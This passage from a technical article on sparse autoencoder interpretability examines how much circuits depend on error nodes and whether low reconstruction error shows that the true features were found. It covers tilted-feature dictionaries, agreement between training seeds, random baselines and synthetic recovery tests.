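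Finally, an error node corrects mistakes in the SAE's reconstruction, whereas a raw instruction doesn't correct the decoded instructions next to it. In the earlier example, the error **b** − **c** supplies the missing **b** and removes the **c** that the SAE wrongly added. An error node is more like a list of byte corrections made by comparing a faulty reassembly with the original program, and even a terrible disassembler could pass the reassembly test with such a list.

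### How much of a circuit depends on errors

Researchers can remove error nodes and see what the model can still do, whereas counting the nodes isn't useful. Marks and colleagues measure the remaining performance with a score called faithfulness. It is 1 if the model performs as well as the original, and 0 if it performs as badly as when every node is set to its average value.

The 2025 version of "Sparse Feature Circuits" reports results for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects. Circuits of about 100 nodes for Pythia and 500 for Gemma accounted for most of the models' performance, but these circuits included error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the models, while removing those in the MLPs and attention layers did less damage.

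The errors weren't enough on their own either, since removing a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task even with every error node in place. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

A follow-up project, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, reports preliminary measurements of this for Gemma-2 2B. The prompts were phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with a plural verb. The researchers kept the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly preferred the right verb, because faithfulness is unstable when the original model's preference is weak.

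In all but the last two layers, they then set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their average values. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, so 87% of the measured performance depended on those errors.

Much of the errors' influence seems to pass through features that the SAEs did find. With the errors still removed, the researchers restored about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on how they removed the errors. So it doesn't follow that 87% of the computation bypassed the features. When a calculation has several steps in a row, removing any one of them can ruin the result. The errors and the features can therefore each appear responsible for nearly all of the performance, and shares measured this way don't have to add up to 100%.

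The researchers suspect that the model builds some features gradually over several layers. The SAE at each layer would then receive only a partly built feature and leave it in the error. The errors could also contain complete features that the SAEs missed, though the researchers find it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss something as common as verb agreement.

A commenter on the post suggested an alternative explanation, that the errors merely keep the activations normal enough for the later layers to work. The researchers replied that when they gave the error nodes their values from the other version of a sentence, the model shifted towards the other verb. The errors must therefore contain some information about the particular sentence. This is more direct evidence of missing computation than the size or predictability of an error, but it concerns one grammatical task in one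 model. The researchers haven't tested whether the effect comes from the linear or the nonlinear error.

### Reporting coverage and correctness separately

Patel's figures for *basalt* distinguish instructions that the assembler rejects from those it encodes incorrectly. For an SAE to have a comparable score, researchers would need a rule for rejecting tokens, chosen before they look at the model's predictions with the errors removed. They could then report:

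- the share of tokens that the rule accepts, which is the coverage;
- the share of accepted tokens on which the KL divergence stays below a stated limit, which is the correctness, along with the worst values;
- both figures separately for rare kinds of text;
- for each circuit, the faithfulness without error nodes as well as with them.

Suppose the rule rejects 1,500 of 10,000 tokens, and the predictions stay within the limit on 8,330 of the remaining 8,500. Coverage is 85% and correctness is 98%. The other 170 tokens matter most, because the SAE fails on them and the rule does not reject them.

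A good rule for rejecting tokens is hard to find. A limit on the length of the error might reject much the same tokens for different SAEs, since Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. But Gurnee found that errors of equal size can do different amounts of damage, and a limit on length would not account for this.

An SAE does not itself signal when its dictionary lacks a feature, so researchers would have to check any rejection rule against the original model and recheck it for each new kind of text.

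## Whether a low error shows that the right features were found

An SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly and still have the wrong features. The reconstruction would leave nothing out, and splicing it into the model would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but a different dictionary might rebuild the same activations equally well.

The three views also differ on whether this possibility is a problem. People who judge a dictionary by spliced loss or by its usefulness can accept several dictionaries for one layer, but someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a network needs to know that the features belong to the network and aren't an accident of one training run.

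Reverse engineers can usually settle such doubts by flipping a bit in the uncertain field and reading what NVIDIA's disassembler prints. One new example can also remove an ambiguity in *CuAssembler*'s equations. An SAE researcher can change a feature and watch the model's output, but no reference tool gives the right name for what changed. More activations also don't help researchers choose between two dictionaries that both reconstruct all of them exactly.

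### A zero-error case with many answers

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even when all the activations lie on one line. Let **v** be a vector of length one, and let every activation be *a***v**, where *a* can be positive or negative. Choose a second vector **u** of length one at right angles to **v**, and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. The dictionary has four directions, **d**₊, **d**₋ and their opposites, where

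$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

If *a* is positive, the encoder gives **d**₊ and **d**₋ a strength of *a*/(2 cos θ) each. If *a* is negative, it gives −**d**₊ and −**d**₋ a strength of |*a*|/(2 cos θ) each. In both cases the parts along **u** cancel, which leaves exactly *a***v**.

For example, write **v** as (1, 0) and **u** as (0, 1), and take cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8. When *a* is 3, each strength is 3/1.2 = 2.5, and the reconstruction is

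$$2.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 2.5\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (3,\ 0)$$

When *a* is −3, the opposite directions give (−3, 0). The error is zero for every activation on the line, and would be for any other angle too. The simplest dictionary contains just (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and uses one feature at a time.

In three dimensions, a second training run could instead learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Both of the new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.36 with (0.6, 0.8, 0). Researchers often require at least 0.7 to count two features as the same, and by that standard the two dictionaries share no features, although both reconstruct the data perfectly.

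Tilted features also give misleading results when a researcher removes them one at a time to see which are important. With cos θ = 0.1 and *a* = 3, each of the two active features has a strength of 15. Removing both causes a squared error of 9, but removing only one raises it to 225, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part.

A penalty on the total strength of the features would favour the simplest dictionary. When *a* is 3, the total is 5 for the pair with cos θ = 0.6 and 3 for the single direction (1, 0). TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so both dictionaries have the same training loss when the limit is at least two.

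### When training can recover the true features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that true features exist and ask whether an SAE would find them. In their model, a matrix *W* holds the features' true directions, and an activation is *W***s**, where **s** lists their true strengths. Their SAE is simpler than most real ones, with no offsets, no sparsity penalty and one matrix shared by the encoder and decoder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues prove that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

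Even with the true directions, the SAE can return the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the true feature strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE recovers strengths of (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Decoding the recovered strengths still gives (0.5, 0.2), so the reconstruction error is zero.

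A better encoder could not have avoided this mistake, because strengths of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) would have produced the same activation, and the SAE receives only the activation.

Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the true features are extremely sparse, so that almost no activation contains more than one. For example, if only the second feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (0, 1) and the SAE correctly returns (0, 1, 0). If it is also true that no two true directions point partly the same way and that the dictionary has exactly as many features as there are true ones, the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Real SAEs are far from this level of sparsity, commonly having dozens of active features per token.

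In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) consider activations with up to *K* active features. They assume that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out, and that the activations include a rich enough variety of every combination of *K* features. They prove that any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity must then contain the same features in a different order. A smaller exact dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

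The tilted pair doesn't contradict this theorem, because it uses two features where one is enough. But the theorem helps only if researchers choose roughly the right size and sparsity, and nobody knows the right values for a language model. Peng and colleagues also assume that true features exist, so the proof can't show that a real model has them.

### Training again with a different seed

If the activations determined the features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained the SAEs in each comparison on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes an SAE's starting weights.

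They paired every feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder's vectors and the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features for an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. The exact threshold for counting two features as a match probably matters little, because most pairs of features were either very similar or clearly different.

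Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other words common in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to punctuation. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might have had no feature for the legal wording. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better explanations.

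These differences need not affect the reconstruction score. Delisle and Tan trained five TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. Excluding the direction in which the activations vary most, the SAEs left 13.9% of the variance unexplained, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points between seeds. But on average, two of these SAEs shared only 46% of their features.

In many language models, a few numbers in some activations are enormous and barely depend on the input. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of Delisle and Tan's ten models lies along one direction, which is the one they set aside. This resembles the one-line case. Each SAE they trained used between 38 and 106 tilted features to rebuild that direction, and these features almost never matched those in another run.

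The tilted features also looked very important when Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The features a researcher would probably study first were therefore less reproducible than average. The dominant direction also inflated explained variance. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

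Delisle and Tan fixed most of this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that matched rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But across the whole dictionary, the share stayed at 44–68%, so the dominant direction accounts for only part of the disagreement between seeds.

### Training on more data

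Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used four SAE designs and three language models. At 5 million activations, loss recovered was only modestly below the reference, and at 25 million it was generally very close. The features took much longer to settle, as these results for Gemma-2-2B show:

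| Training activations | ReLU features matched in the reference | BatchTopK features matched in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match. When they required only that the encoder and decoder agree on the partner, without a minimum similarity, the BatchTopK figure at 5 million was 66.6%. That looser standard can pair features that have little in common. In one of their ReLU examples, it paired a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

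The matches may also overstate how much the training data determine the features. In two of the three published pairs, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which would make their features more alike.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. Their proof assumes that every best solution contains the same features. More data can bring an SAE closer to a best solution, but it can't make that solution unique.

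### Random networks and random dictionaries

A score is weak evidence of learned features if a random system gets a similar one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, these SAEs had reconstruction scores and automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

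A random network still carries information about its input tokens, so an SAE can probably find a feature for a particular word or type of word and get a good score for it. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the features in a trained model are the right ones, though they might be. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing against random networks routinely and measuring how abstract the features are.

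In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

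They conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. The details support this better for some measures than for others:

- Explained variance, for one design with about 160 active features, was 0.85 after full training, 0.79 with directions near their random start and 0.58 with fixed random directions.
- Explanations of individual features scored 0.90 after full training and 0.88 with directions near their random start.
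- When a probe could use only one feature, its accuracy with 225 active features was 0.70 for both the fully trained SAE and the one with fixed random directions.
- On RAVEL, the test in which researchers try to move Paris to Japan without changing its language, full training scored 0.72 to 0.74 and fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Directions near their random start reached 0.78.

The baseline with movable directions is not completely random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. This SAE may score well because it has learned something about the real features.

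The fixed random directions are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse on explained variance and RAVEL. The probing result is the most damaging. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to track almost any concept by chance, so finding a good feature with a probe is weak evidence that training put it there. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

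### Choosing the features first

An ordinary test of an SAE starts with an activation, but researchers can also start with the features, much as assembler developers can start with text. They choose feature strengths **f**, decode them into an activation, and check whether the encoder recovers the same strengths:

$$\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\mathbf{f})) = \mathbf{f}$$

This can expose a fault that the ordinary test misses. In the dictionary with cos θ = 0.6, a strength of 2.5 for (0.6, 0.8) and zero for everything else gives the activation (1.5, 2). The encoder measures only the first number, so it wrongly returns a strength of 1.25 for both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The simplest dictionary passes, because a strength of 3 for (1, 0) gives the activation (3, 0), and the encoder returns 3 for the same feature.

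The outcome of the reverse test depends on which feature strengths a researcher tries. If they used only combinations that the SAE produces on real activations, where both tilted features are equally strong, the tilted dictionary would pass too. Someone defending that dictionary could also object that the model never produces the activation (1.5, 2), because all the model's activations lie on the line. The reverse test therefore checks whether the encoder can tell the features apart when they vary independently, which may or may not happen in the model.

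A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can perfectly reconstruct any two-dimensional activation with non-negative entries, but it only copies those entries.

The test is more informative if researchers build the activations from known features and then train a new SAE without giving it those features. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, advantages that no SAE for a real model has.

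When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, where a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a success. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the activations must have contained enough information to identify the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

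Scores can be high with so few correct features partly because common features dominate the average. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity.

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features that were active independently of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. A synthetic test can show whether a training method finds sparse features when they exist, but not whether a language model builds its activations from such features.

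### How much the differences matter

Two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. Two pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and a fixed rule converts coordinates from one pair to the other. Similarly, Gerasimov et al., cited by both Ghosh et al. and Delisle and Tan, found that individual SAE features often failed to recur between seeds, but the subspaces they spanned largely did recur. The unstable features also carried little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction.

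Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses. Such a decomposition is enough to supply a hypothesis to check by other means, but inspecting every feature in it can't rule out a dangerous one, because the features change with the random seed used to train the SAE.

Defenders can argue, with limited support, that the features that recur are the ones that matter. After Delisle and Tan dealt with the dominant direction, the ten most important features matched between seeds at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary. But across all features in their standard SAEs, the rank correlation between importance and reproducibility was only 0.11 to 0.19. They also measured importance by average loss, which hardly reflects rare inputs.

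The strongest evidence for stable features comes from Peng and colleagues. They prove that, under their assumptions, an SAE too small for all the true features still finds the most common ones, and that larger SAEs find more. They tested this on two embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features.

About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap between seeds as dictionaries grew. The two results are compatible because a larger dictionary can keep the common features and add many rare ones that depend on the seed.

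Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal component analysis. Changing the text is a stricter test than changing the seed. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, so repeating it can't show that those directions belong to the model. Directions that appear again when the data changes are less likely to come from the method or the data alone.

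These results still leave many features without a match, and they come from embeddings, not from activations inside a language model. An embedding is the final output of the model that produces it, so there are no later layers in which to test whether that model uses the features.

Better training may narrow the gap further. In Delisle and Tan's comparison on GPT-2, SAEs with the original ReLU design and its penalty on strength shared 78% of their features between seeds, compared with 47% for TopK. In an ordinary SAE, the vector that detects a feature and the direction that rebuilds it can drift apart during training. Brzozowski and Chung's method forces the inner product of the two to equal one for every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, this made SAEs with different seeds more alike and also improved reconstruction.

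Greater agreement between runs doesn't always mean better features. Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs, another design meant to be stable, appeared stable only because the runs shared a starting point. Raising agreement can also worsen the reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan raised the penalty on feature strength in TopK SAEs for Pythia-1.4B, the share of features that matched between two seeds eventually rose from 62.5% to 92.8%. By then, only about eight features were active per token, and the variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction had risen from 23% to 54%.
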